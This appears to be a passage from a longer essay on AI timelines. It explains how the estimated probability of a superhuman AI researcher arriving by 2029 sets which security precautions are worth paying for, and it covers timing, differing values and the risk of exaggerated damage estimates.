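Suppose a security programme costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if a superhuman AI researcher arrives by the end of 2029. It is worth paying for if the chance of that is above 5%. A more disruptive measure that has the same benefit but costs $12 billion is worth paying for only if the chance is above 60%. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% should therefore reject the second measure but fund the first, even though she thinks the AI probably won't arrive by then and the money will be wasted.

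She could still design the expensive measure now and start it if the probability passes 60%. In the earlier example, success at designing evaluations would raise the probability to 77%, which is enough. Waiting for stronger evidence works only if the measure can take effect quickly. If it needs two years, it may come too late to be useful, and she has to include that risk in the calculation.

People who share a forecast may still choose different precautions. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist, who may weigh security against innovation differently. Their disagreement is about values, so more evidence about AI would not necessarily resolve it.

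The rule is easy to abuse. If someone can assume any amount of damage, even a one-in-a-billion chance will seem to justify any precaution. The estimate of the damage and the claim that the precaution would work therefore need evidence as much as the date does. Precautions can also cause harm, which should be weighed against their benefits. A pause, for example, might delay useful medicines or give an advantage to a less careful developer.

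The evidence for an early date is already strong enough to justify inexpensive preparations, such as better security and outside monitoring of AI research, but not plans that work only if the early date is right. Zvi, who gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly less than an even chance, thinks a plan is inadequate if it assumes more time than that. He also rejects any plan that depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.
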